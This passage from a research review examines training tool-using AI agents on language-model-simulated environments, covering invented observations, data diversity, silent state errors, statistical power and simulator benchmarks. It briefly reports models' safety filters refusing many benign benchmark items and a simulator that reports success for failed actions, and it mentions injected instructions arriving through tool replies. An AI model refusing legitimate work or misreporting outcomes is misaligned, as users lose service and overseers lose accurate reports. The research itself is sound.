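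Most of this benefit was reduced forgetting. RL in one environment usually made the model worse at the others, and in eight of the nine comparisons the agent trained with extra details still scored below the model before RL. Too much irrelevant text also made the original tasks hard to learn. The experiment is still good evidence that incidental details can help. It is also evidence against realism being what matters most, since training on abstract Sokoban puzzles preserved other skills better than training on the more lifelike household simulator. Liu and colleagues call this comparison between environments only indicative because they had just four. The added details never changed what an action did, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can tolerate a wrong booking confirmation.

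Wording may be the least useful thing to vary. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on single-turn tool-use tasks altered in 22 ways. Typos and paraphrases lowered scores by less than five percentage points, while misleading tool names and descriptions lowered them by about 40 and errors from the tools themselves by about 30. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with varied wording, distracting extra tools and misleading descriptions. Misleading descriptions lowered this model's score by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 for a model trained on clean tasks. Tool errors lowered it by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5, although its training contained no tool errors. Most changes of wording already have little effect on current models, so training with a simulator that only rephrases requests has little left to improve.

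### Situations that real logs lack

Records of real work cover what people happened to do with the systems available to them, and they contain few rare failures. Developers can't safely fill the gaps by letting an untrained agent experiment on live software. Chen and colleagues point out that some actions, such as deleting an item from a real website, can't be undone, and that many sites can't be reliably reset. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) adds that people can't write simulated tools and tasks by hand at the scale training requires, and describes a way to generate both automatically.

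Invented tools can also prevent memorisation. An agent that always trains with the same booking system may memorise that system's function names instead of learning to read documentation. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) therefore gives each task its own set of tools. It also rewrites over-explicit requests into vague ones, because a request that spells out every step leads to nearly identical attempts.

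DreamGym chooses which tasks to build on by computing the variance of the agent's rewards over several attempts at each task. If a proportion $p$ of the attempts succeed, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.25 when half succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. The simulator then writes harder variations of the high-variance tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed this step, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. The comparison changes both the number of different tasks and their difficulty, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from new situations. The new tasks are also variations on existing ones, so they stay close to the simulator's real training data. Tasks further from those data would run into the problem of unfamiliar states described earlier.

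Language models left to themselves seem to write a narrow range of simple tool-use examples. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the contents of three widely used tool-use datasets, two of them written entirely by language models. More than 75% of the tools in each dataset only looked up information, rather than changing records or processing data. In over 90% of the model-written examples, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had a length of two or less. One dataset, ToolACE, averaged 1.74 tool calls per example. An agent trained on such data would get little practice at, say, cancelling one booking and using the resulting credit to pay for another.

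The third dataset, built from real public APIs, also consisted mostly of look-up tools, because services that change something usually require accounts and authorisation. Shi and colleagues got more variety by converting code from real tool servers into runnable functions and planning tasks around dependent calls, which raised the average to 5.47 calls. A language model still wrote the functions and tasks, but real code and an explicit plan determined what it wrote about.

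### How repetitive the inventions are

The same narrowness appears in the values that models invent for tool calls, such as cities, stock tickers and currencies. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) found that US dollars dominated the currency field in ToolACE. They measured variety by drawing 20 values of one type, grouping similar ones and computing the entropy of the groups. Repeatedly asking a model for values gave an average entropy of 1.85 bits, or about 3.6 equally common groups. ToolACE reached only 3.44 bits, or about 11 groups, even after a model had swapped in alternative values. Showing the model its earlier choices and asking for different ones gave 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 values.

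Greenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on equal-sized samples from three datasets. The model trained on their more varied data scored 85.2% on the BFCL tool-calling benchmark, against 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen, a dataset based on real APIs. This fits the view that invented variety helps, although their data also contained harder distractor tools, which may explain part of the difference.

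Different models often make the same choices, so using several simulators may add less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They warn against generalising from this result, because time was among the least varied of their 12 topics. They also dispute the broader claim that language models have converged on a "hivemind", partly because the original work did not compare the models with people. In their tests, changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

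*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes some of the repetition to the lack of memory between batches, since a model that can't see its earlier outputs keeps returning to the most probable ones. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) gives another cause, citing evidence that human raters prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards stereotypes during training.

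Developers can counter this by specifying the variation themselves. In *Privasis* (2026), a project that generates fictional personal records, variety dropped sharply when the team stopped specifying each record's type and format. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite real records, and the results were slightly more varied than the originals, while a purely synthetic set of conversations fell into dense clusters.

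More variety can also introduce errors. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, can make the labels in synthetic data less accurate. Greenstein and colleagues found that varying the values in every call of a multi-step example produced too many implausible combinations, so they varied only one call and let the model fill in the others to match. A simulator has the same problem over a whole episode, because if it gives an unusual flight date in one reply, every later reply has to agree with it.

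Repetition could also carry over to the trained agent. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites studies in which student models inherited and amplified their teacher's lack of variety. Li and colleagues warn in their survey of training environments that agents may overfit to surface patterns when environments are too alike.

### Feedback that is easier to learn from

Real software was not designed for training agents. Web pages change between visits, servers fail, and automatic checks sometimes misjudge the result. When Chen and colleagues trained agents on WebArena's own sites, they could run only four sessions at once and had to restart the servers by hand. Some episodes did not execute properly, and WebArena's checker graded some tasks wrongly. A simulator can run many sessions in parallel and present a page without the clutter that hides the result of an action.

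On WebShop, success rose faster and more steadily during the first 40 training steps in DreamGym than in the real environment. Chen and colleagues attribute this to denser and more consistent feedback, but the reward was no denser, since DreamGym gives 1 for success at the end and nothing before. The cleaner observations and the choice of tasks are more likely causes. Task choice matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

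The quality of the simulator's replies still mattered. When the simulator replied without step-by-step reasoning, DreamGym's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. GPT-4o rated those replies as less informative and more prone to hallucination, so the drop can't be attributed to hallucination alone. It still weakens any claim that invented content has no effect on the trained agent.

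An agent trained on helpful feedback can also come to rely on it. A simulator might answer a failed refund request with "this fare is not refundable, but you can offer a travel credit", where the real system returns only an error code. An agent trained on the simulator's reply gets no practice in working out the next step from an error code. Zhou and colleagues saw a related weakness in a model trained on clean tasks. They replaced the result of its first tool call with an error, such as a timeout, and gave it another turn. In 47% of its failures, the model made no further tool call, and often told the user to try again later.

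## Experiments that can separate useful variety from harmful error

Agents often score higher on a benchmark after training on simulated trajectories, but that doesn't mean the invented content helped, or even that it was harmless. Simulated data differs from the data it replaces in several ways besides being invented, and any of these could raise the score by more than the inventions lower it.

### What else changes along with the data

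Li and colleagues' test of Simia-SFT, which writes whole trajectories in a single call, changed several things at once. They compared agents trained on its output with agents trained on the seed trajectories alone, so the amount of data grew eighteenfold. The teachers were GPT-5 and o4-mini, and a small model can improve by imitating stronger ones even if the simulated replies are poor. The seeds also closely resembled the airline and retail tasks used for testing, so each simulated trajectory could keep correct content from its seed even if other parts were invented.

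Simulated data also usually covers more kinds of task. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) kept the number of training tasks fixed, at totals from 128 to 1,024, and varied how many apps they came from. A wide range of apps mattered as the number of tasks grew. A simulator makes new apps easy to add, but the same apps written as executable code might help just as much. The simulator's clearer error messages may also cause faster learning. Rewriting the real system's error codes as equally clear sentences would test this without adding invented content.

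Evaluation can also mislead, because an agent tested in the simulator that trained it gets credit for any behaviour the simulator overrates. Even benchmarks that execute tool calls often use a language model to play the customer. *τ²-Bench* reports errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations, including critical errors in 12%. In telecom tasks, where tools and a mock phone constrain what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. An agent trained with similar simulated customers may have learned to handle their quirks.

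In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, a Stanford project report, Wu and Khatua describe a method that gave good results on synthetic data but failed on real data. They wanted a model that comments on Reddit posts as real users do. Using GRPO, they trained one model on 10,000 model-written comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same pipeline and computing power. The reward measured how similar each generated comment was to a reference comment. It rose steadily on the synthetic comments but barely changed on the real ones.

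Each curve follows a different model on its own training data, so the curves don't show that gains on synthetic data vanished on real data. Wu and Khatua say only that the method would "likely" also fail at test time. Real comments may also be harder for any model to match. They measured how predictable each kind of comment was to Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset. Comments by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while human comments covered a much wider and less predictable range. A rising reward may therefore show only that the target was easy, and the same could happen when a tool-using agent trains on a simulator's replies.

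### Changing only the observations

Using equal amounts of simulated and real data rules out data quantity as an explanation for a difference between the agents, but researchers have to decide how to measure quantity. The same number of trajectories can contain very different numbers of tokens if real tools return long records and the simulator returns short ones. Since SFT normally masks observations, the number of agent-written tokens is a better measure of how much training each agent receives. Even a well-matched comparison doesn't show which feature of the data made the difference. It also doesn't show which data a developer with a fixed budget should buy, because the same money pays for many more simulated trajectories.

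A sharper test keeps the teacher's actions and changes only the tool replies. Researchers run each recorded tool call in real software, save the true reply, and train one agent on the histories with invented replies and another on the same histories with true ones. Zeng and colleagues made this kind of swap by putting real file contents into their simulated programming histories. However, they didn't train a model on the same histories with the simulated contents left in, so their results don't show how much the swap contributed.

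The swap works only while the same next action is correct for both replies. If the simulator lists Nina Cho as a regular member and the real database lists her as silver, swapping in the true record leaves the agent's old baggage charge in place, and SFT would teach that mistake. Researchers can instead let the teacher continue from the true reply as soon as the two replies require different actions. This is closer to how developers would collect data, but it changes the actions as well as the observations. If Nina isn't in the real database, researchers have to load her record before running anything.

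In robotics, *WorldSimProbe* (2026) gave three video simulators the same starting images and robot actions, then trained a policy on each simulator's output. All three policies succeeded 78–86% of the time on standard trajectories, but on unfamiliar ones they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, in the same order as the simulators' measured accuracy. With only three simulators and one task, that order had a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. The result is still a good reason to test unfamiliar situations, since a standard benchmark would have shown little difference between the policies.

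Running the actions again also needs checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 mid-task states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, restored them, and continued with a fixed set of actions. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and saving that too removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another or checking the final verdicts would not have revealed the fault, because the copies all agreed and the verdicts never changed. In a swap experiment, the same fault would make true replies differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the simulator.

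### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can also make copies of a set of true trajectories and corrupt a different share of the steps in each, such as 0%, 5%, 20% and 50%. They can then see whether the trained agent's performance falls steadily as errors increase, falls only beyond some point, or rises at first. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), which disturbs training episodes to make agents more robust, caps the noisy share at 50% and repeats each experiment four times. However, random errors may not resemble a simulator's errors, which can all be biased in the same direction.

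The dispute is largely about which errors matter, so the most informative version of the experiment corrupts only one kind of detail in each dataset. Researchers change incidental details, such as Nina's street address, in one dataset and consequential ones, such as her membership level, in the other. If a program can work out the correct action from the airline's policy, it can also sort the edits by changing one field, recomputing the correct action, and labeling the edit incidental if the action stays the same. Both datasets need the same number of edits, and the edits should look equally plausible, or the agent may just react to strange-looking records.

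Researchers also have to decide whether a consequential edit should change the agent's recorded action. They can raise Nina's level to gold and leave the old charge in place, or have the teacher recalculate the charge from the edited record. Comparing agents trained on each version would show whether the harm comes from false facts or from episodes that contradict themselves.

### Masks and filters

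Loss masking can show how an error reaches the agent. If an agent repeats invented facts only when observations count towards the loss, it probably learned them by being trained to predict those observations. If it repeats them even with observations masked, it may have learned them from its teacher's thoughts and actions. Researchers can also mask what the agent wrote just after a wrong observation, so that the model reads the error but doesn't learn to imitate the response. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) similarly argues that "authentic errors belong in context, not in targets". Its matched tests on 8-billion-parameter models give what it calls directional evidence, and the clearest gain came from a different design choice.

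Masking leaves the error in the context, so this method can't show what the agent would have learned without the error. Masking the agent's own tokens also leaves less text to train on. A fair control would mask the same number of agent tokens at random.

Filtering experiments need a similar control. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates training data for agents that operate computers, removed each of its five quality checks in turn and retrained a 4-billion-parameter model. The average score fell by 2.6 to 9.3 points, but one of the checks concerned task difficulty, so the comparison mixes the effect of errors with that of other properties. To isolate errors, researchers would compare a filtered dataset with one from which they had removed the same number of trajectories at random. *RODS* (2026) used a random control to test its task selection. Its method generates variations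 of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Picking tasks at random instead lowered the score by 4.75%, so more data alone didn't explain the gain.

The randomly removed trajectories should also match those the filter discards in length and difficulty. Longer tasks give the simulator more chances to make a mistake, so a filter that catches mistakes also tends to leave shorter and easier tasks.

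### Judges and measures of data quality

With fewer resources, researchers can have a language model read the trajectories and mark the errors. Without a reference, this judge can check only whether a reply is plausible and consistent with the rest of the transcript. *GlobeBench* (2026) cites a kind of error found by *EnvSimBench*, in which the simulator makes up a rule violation and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted. A judge that sees only the transcript may well accept the refusal, but it can catch the error if it also has the real tool's output, provided that the tool started from the same state as the simulator. Catching silent state errors also requires comparing the stored states.

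Even an accurate judge can't tell whether an error affected training. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that reading finished transcripts can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanies it. In a safety benchmark they examined, the harmful instruction arrived through a service's reply in 84.9% of successful attacks. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks had been built to deliver it that way, so the first figure is little evidence that agents trust such replies too much. Similarly, finding invented replies in most of an agent's failed episodes means little unless they are less common in its successes.

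Researchers can test measures of data quality by damaging data in known ways. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) did this for synthetic datasets used to test agents. They distinguish validity (whether the tool calls and final answer do what the user asked), fidelity (how closely the data resembles real data) and diversity. In one test, they masked words in real conversations about tourist attractions and had a model fill the gaps. In another, they replaced part of the dataset with copies of a single conversation.

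| Measure | Words refilled, 10% → 90% | Copies of one conversation, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers that resemble a real one | 64% → 24% | 98% → 88% |
| Real answers with a similar synthetic one | 93% → 69% | 82% → 49% |
| Variety of wording and meaning (Vendi score) | 10.8 → 25.0 | 9.2 → 1.5 |
| Variety of cities and attraction types (entropy) | 4.2 → 2.5 | 4.1 → 0.6 |

The Vendi score is roughly the number of clearly different conversations in a dataset. The score more than doubled when more words were refilled, although the conversations covered a narrower mix of cities and attraction types. A developer who looked only at the Vendi score would think the data had become much more useful.

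The team also spoiled some examples by giving their tool calls inputs that did not satisfy the request. The measured validity rate fell by about one percentage point for each percentage point of spoiled examples. The judge had no reference answer, and on 100 examples its agreement with human reviewers had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The planted errors contradicted the request, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would detect a plausible but false customer record.

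In a case study in the same paper, variety and error increased together. The team started with a dataset short of some attraction types and replaced keywords in the requests, for example changing "art" to "sporting". Overall diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.00 to 0.82, partly because the assistant might still ask a user who now wanted a sporting attraction whether they preferred museums or concerts. Generating whole new conversations with GPT-4o-mini gave a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99, so more variety doesn't have to bring many more errors. But Wang, Maddi and colleagues didn't train agents on this data, so we can't tell from the scores how much an agent would gain from the extra variety or lose from the errors.

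### Crossing real and invented observations with task diversity

To separate the benefit of variety from the harm of error, an experiment has to vary them independently. The simplest design has four training sets, each with 1,000 tasks. Two sets draw their tasks from 4 apps and two from 40. For each number of apps, one set has real observations, produced by running the apps' code, and the other has invented ones, with the same tasks and teacher. All four sets have the same number of trajectories and agent-written tokens, and researchers test every agent on real software that appears in none of them. Because four apps might resemble the test software by chance, researchers should repeat the 4-app conditions with several random choices of apps.

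The success rates below are made up to show what different theories would predict:

| Theory | Real, 4 apps | Invented, 4 apps | Real, 40 apps | Invented, 40 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions have no effect | 45% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Inventions always do harm | 45% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Inventions make up for a lack of task variety | 45% | 50% | 55% | 55% |

Many developers would compare a small real dataset with a broad simulated one, because broad real data is expensive. If inventions always do harm, this comparison gives 45% for the real data and 50% for the simulated data, so the simulated data seems to have helped. The other two columns show that the wider range of tasks raised the score, and that the inventions lowered it by five points at both levels of diversity.

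Testing the third theory requires all four agents. The theory predicts that inventions help by five points with 4 apps and not at all with 40. To find out whether the invented variety was in the incidental details, researchers could add a version of the trajectories that keeps the real consequences of each action but randomises names, addresses and other irrelevant fields.

### How many test episodes this takes

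A difference of five points is easy to miss. Suppose one agent really succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

independent test episodes. The third theory in the table compares two differences, and the noise in four success rates enters the result. Detecting a five-point effect of this kind takes about 3,100 episodes for each of the four agents.

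Common benchmarks are much smaller. *τ²-Bench* lists 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, but the released data has 114 retail tasks, according to EvalScope's *tau2 bench* documentation. Running all 164 released tasks four times gives 656 episodes. If the episodes were independent, that would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7.7 points. A single run is far less precise. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* page reports that GPT-5 scored 58.0% in one run of the airline tasks, with a standard error of 7.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 72%.

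Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because an easy task tends to succeed every time and a hard one to fail every time. If runs of the same task have correlation $\rho$ and each task is run $K$ times, the variance of the average score is $1 + (K-1)\rho$ times what it would be with the same number of independent episodes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\rho$ one third. At that correlation, 656 episodes with four runs per task carry only as much information as 328 independent ones. The correlation varies a lot in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each file-editing task 13 times, and the variance of the differences between conditions grew by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure. At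 a factor of 12.4, running each task 13 times gives barely more information than running it once.

Testing both agents on the same tasks recovers some precision, because the difficulty they share cancels out. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each task per agent, Miller gives the smallest reliably detectable difference as

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each agent's result varies when it repeats a task. If success rates are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the smallest detectable difference with four runs of the 164 tasks is 8.9 points. No number of runs can lower it below 6.3. Two agents trained from the same base model on the same tasks may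 be more closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, ten runs of each task would be enough to detect a difference of 4.9 points.

Adding tasks therefore often helps more than adding runs. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, ran each of 13 models 16 times on 84 tasks, but could still reliably detect only differences of 9.2 points or more between a typical pair of models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero.

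All of these calculations treat the trained agents as fixed, but training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed produces a somewhat different agent. Suppose the success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. With one training run per dataset, the difference between two agents then has a standard error of 2.8 points before any test noise, so a gap of five points would not be statistically significant. Four training runs per dataset would halve the standard error, but the crossed design would then require sixteen trained agents.

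## How often model simulators get the environment wrong

*EnvSimBench* compares single simulated steps with the results of real code. Its conditions favour the simulator, because at each step the model receives the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's source code. Simia's simulator is given no code and has to infer the state from the conversation.

### Predicting one step from the code

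Liu and colleagues ran a GPT-4o-mini agent in 191 generated environments, such as a fund-management system, and recorded the state before and after every tool call. They selected 400 of these calls from 167 environments. Of the 400, 20 failed, 80 succeeded without changing the state, and 300 made between one and twelve changes to it. The tested model writes the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. A program applies the changes and checks that the resulting state is identical to the real one. It scores the reply separately, also by exact match.

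When nothing should change, the seven models left the state alone 99–100% of the time. When something should, they got the new state right in only 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23% (Qwen3.5-397B) of cases. The team later built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes, and the results were similar:

| Changes the call should make | State correct, original set | State correct, larger set |
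|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Each range runs from the worst model to the best. The partial recovery in the last row of the original set comes from calls that repeat one simple change. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar counts as ten changes, but a model only has to continue the pattern. Calls that change several different kinds of things at once are much harder.

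The near-perfect scores in the first row are easy to get, because a model gets the state right by reporting no changes. But the agent sees only the reply, and on successful calls that changed nothing, the models' replies matched the real ones 65–84% of the time.

Many of the errors are omissions. When a call should have made at least three changes and the model got the state wrong, it usually left out any new record that the call should have created, such as a log entry for returned equipment. Other errors come from patterns the models learned from similar systems. In one sample, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, and the real code accepted them all. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid.

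Different models sometimes make the same mistake. Those three models invented the same latitude errors, and four models in the equipment example wrote the same wrong status, a plausible word that isn't in the code. A developer who alternates between simulators to average out their errors would still pass some shared errors on to the agent.

### Correct replies with a wrong state

Silent state errors, where the reply is exactly right but the state is wrong, were common. Liu and colleagues report that these errors made up 50–64% of the state failures from four models on calls that should have made three or more changes. Their breakdown by number of changes implies higher rates for calls with three to six changes, at 61% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 79% for GLM-5. Because the models failed on most of these calls, silent errors occurred in roughly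 half to two-thirds of the calls.

In one sample, a service checks one-time passwords. When it accepts a password, it should update five fields, including one that marks the verification as done and one that records the time. Six of the seven models gave the right reply, but none got all five fields right. Three of those six failed to mark the verification as done. If the agent's next request required a verified user, a simulator working from that state would refuse it, even though the previous reply had reported success.

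A silent error does no harm until something, such as a later tool call or a final check of the database, reads the incorrect value. *EnvSimBench* can't show how often that happens, because every sample starts from a correct state.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had far fewer silent errors, mainly because they often returned the bare message without the data structure around it, which counts as a wrong reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer simulators because their errors are easier to notice, but that seems doubtful. On calls that failed, Claude's reply didn't match the real system's in 85% of cases, although its state was right every time, so a mismatch is poor evidence of a wrong state. A developer who has replaced the real system with a simulator also has no true reply to compare against.

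### How much of the failure comes from the scoring

Under exact matching, some predictions count as failures even though no simulator could get them right. In the password example, Qwen3.5 got four fields right but wrote a time 34 seconds later than the real one, so the whole prediction counted as a failure. Values generated when the code runs, mostly timestamps and record numbers, appear in 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes.

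The six models with published figures got the state right in 8–19% of calls that should have made three or more changes. Even if we count every failure that involved a run-time value as correct, including those with other mistakes, the figures rise only to 30–42%, so the models would still get most of these calls wrong.

The main test also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek's score on state-changing calls rose from 10% to 19%, but the other models' scores moved by less than three percentage points and the best reached only 25%. This is surprising because the task is essentially to trace a program, and the prompt contains all of its code and stored data. Run-time values can't fully explain the results if they appear in only about a quarter of the harder failures.

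Some groups in the original set contain only four to six samples, but the larger set shows the same steep decline, so the small sample sizes are less of a concern. With 100 samples, Gemini's accuracy was 81% for one change (95% interval 72–88%) and 5% for five changes (2–10%).

The overall score of 33–42% shouldn't be read as the error rate of a typical training episode, because half the samples involve three to six changes by design, while many agents spend most of their steps looking things up. Errors still accumulate even when the changes are simple. If a simulator gets each single-field change right 81% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the state is fully correct after four such changes in only 43% of episodes. The 2% error per step used earlier to illustrate the accumulation bound looks optimistic for steps that change the state.

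### A small simulator trained for the job

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 recorded steps from environments outside the benchmark. It got the state right in 45.3% of the 400 samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the much larger models without reasoning. The 12-sample lead could easily be chance, but it is useful that a model this small can match them. The small model was better with one to four changes but no better with five, where it got 2% right.

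A version of the simulator trained only on state-changing steps had slightly better state accuracy overall, 47.5%, but it never replied correctly to a call that failed or changed nothing, because it had learned to report a successful update every time. An agent trained with this simulator would receive success messages for its failed actions.

The practical test of this simulator, described earlier, counted only how many generated environments passed a quality check. The team acknowledges that the test is partly circular, because the check resembles the simulator's training data. The team didn't train any agents in the 13 extra environments, so we don't know whether those environments would improve an agent.

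### What has to match and what only has to be plausible

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores simulators more leniently. Its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, contains 2,170 steps from episodes in which strong agents worked in real environments. It covers seven domains: external services reached through tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, and Android, browser and desktop screens described in text. The simulator reads the real history and the agent's next action, then predicts the observation. The benchmark doesn't score the hidden state separately, so a silent error goes unnoticed.

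GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality (complete without being wordy). The final score is the average of these grades, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of predictions were correct.

The judge's instructions for the command line divide content into three kinds:

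| Content | Example | What the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the episode | A file the agent wrote earlier | An exact match |
| Already in the environment | The version of a preinstalled compiler | The right format and a plausible value |
| Created at run time | A timestamp or process number | The right format and a value in a sensible range |

The instructions for tool calls similarly allow for private data that the simulator can't know. If the real airline listed Nina Cho as a silver member and the simulator called her "regular", the reply could still earn a high grade. This standard is sensible for training, since the agent can practise the baggage policy on either record, but it is too lenient for a developer who wants to know how an agent would do with a particular company's customers.

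Even with these allowances, the highest overall score was 58.7, achieved by the team's own simulator, the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld. GPT-5.4 was just behind with 58.3. Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions under all three judge models the team tried, although some judges graded more harshly than others.

Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 70.1 for tool calls and 68.5 for software engineering. This is partly because a simulator has no access to what a live search engine returned on a given day, yet the search instructions strictly require its output to match the real result. But errors in search results also matter more than most other errors, because many are false claims about the outside world, like the false Nobel Prize winner in the earlier example.

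Zuo and colleagues also wrote programs to check three abilities. The first is following explicit instructions about the simulation, such as making a command fail in a particular way. The second is reproducing failures that the real environment would produce, such as when an agent tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 passed 89% of these tests on the command line but 65% in software engineering, and MiniMax-M2.7 passed 50% and 27%. The third is keeping track of earlier changes over a long episode, where the best scores were 56% on the command line and 62% in software engineering.

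### Newer models

The most recent test, *GlobeBench*, covers 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and ran the general-purpose ones with high reasoning settings. Each of its 1,632 items has a reference answer from executed code. Its filters keep only items whose answers can be worked out from the visible history, so the objection about unknowable timestamps mostly doesn't apply. GPT-6 Astra still passed only 49.6% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. For 631 of the items, no model passed.

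Success depended heavily on how far an action's effects spread. The average success rate was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the objects it named, and 5.1% when other objects had to change too. In their survey of text simulators, Li and colleagues report that models simulating company software also often miss an action's knock-on effects.

The 5.1% figure should be interpreted with care because nearly all of those items are long artificial audits that fail if a single value is wrong. In one, the answer depends on a number that earlier actions set or changed 49 times over 720 turns but never displayed. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated 89, while Grok 4.6 calculated 262 and then applied all the rules correctly to that wrong number. Few customer-service episodes require anything like this. The ranking also understates the performance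 of some Claude models because their safety filters refused many items. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 26.4% of all items but 45% of those it didn't refuse.

Long histories may not in themselves lower success. Success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared items built from the same template. That comparison covers histories of up to about 300 turns and provides little evidence about the longest audits.

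Progress between model versions on AgentWorldBench has been slow. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven domains with the original instructions and judge. The model averaged 59.7, compared with 57.9 for GPT-5.4 on the same four.

### Whole episodes and invented success

All these tests start each step from a correct history. To see how errors build up, Long and colleagues had an agent play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, once in the real game and once with a language model simulating it. They then replayed the simulated run's actions in the real game. The agent completed 93% of 100 tasks in the real game and 97% in the simulation, but only 3% of the simulated runs worked when replayed. In SciWorld, a game about science experiments, the agent completed 92.5% of 40 tasks in the simulation, and 45% worked when replayed.

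In one ALFWorld run, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The real game would have done nothing, but the simulator reported that the object was in place, and its later replies were all consistent with that. Such an error could teach an agent a false rule if the simulator repeated it consistently. Invented refusals, like those in the wildlife example, may be less common. In *GlobeBench*, models predicted an error in only 1.2% of cases where the action should have succeeded.

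The 3% may overstate how often the simulator was wrong, because many household tasks end with putting an object somewhere, and a mistake about one command could ruin most of the episodes. Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a stored state and a guide compiled from 40 recorded games. The agent's success in the simulation fell to 88%, but 85% of the runs worked in the real game. On single-step predictions in seven other environments, the same method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score only from 69.5 to 75.9. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the environments differ, but a modest change in an average fidelity score could accompany a large change in how many episodes would work in reality.

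## Training on simulated against real trajectories

In published comparisons, agents trained on simulated trajectories usually perform almost as well in real software as agents trained on real trajectories, and sometimes better, even though simulators make many mistakes. "Real" here means that working code produced the replies, and the code belongs to a benchmark or a fixed collection of documents rather than a company's live systems. None of these studies used the crossed design described earlier, so each result has several possible explanations.

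### Imitation with equal amounts of data

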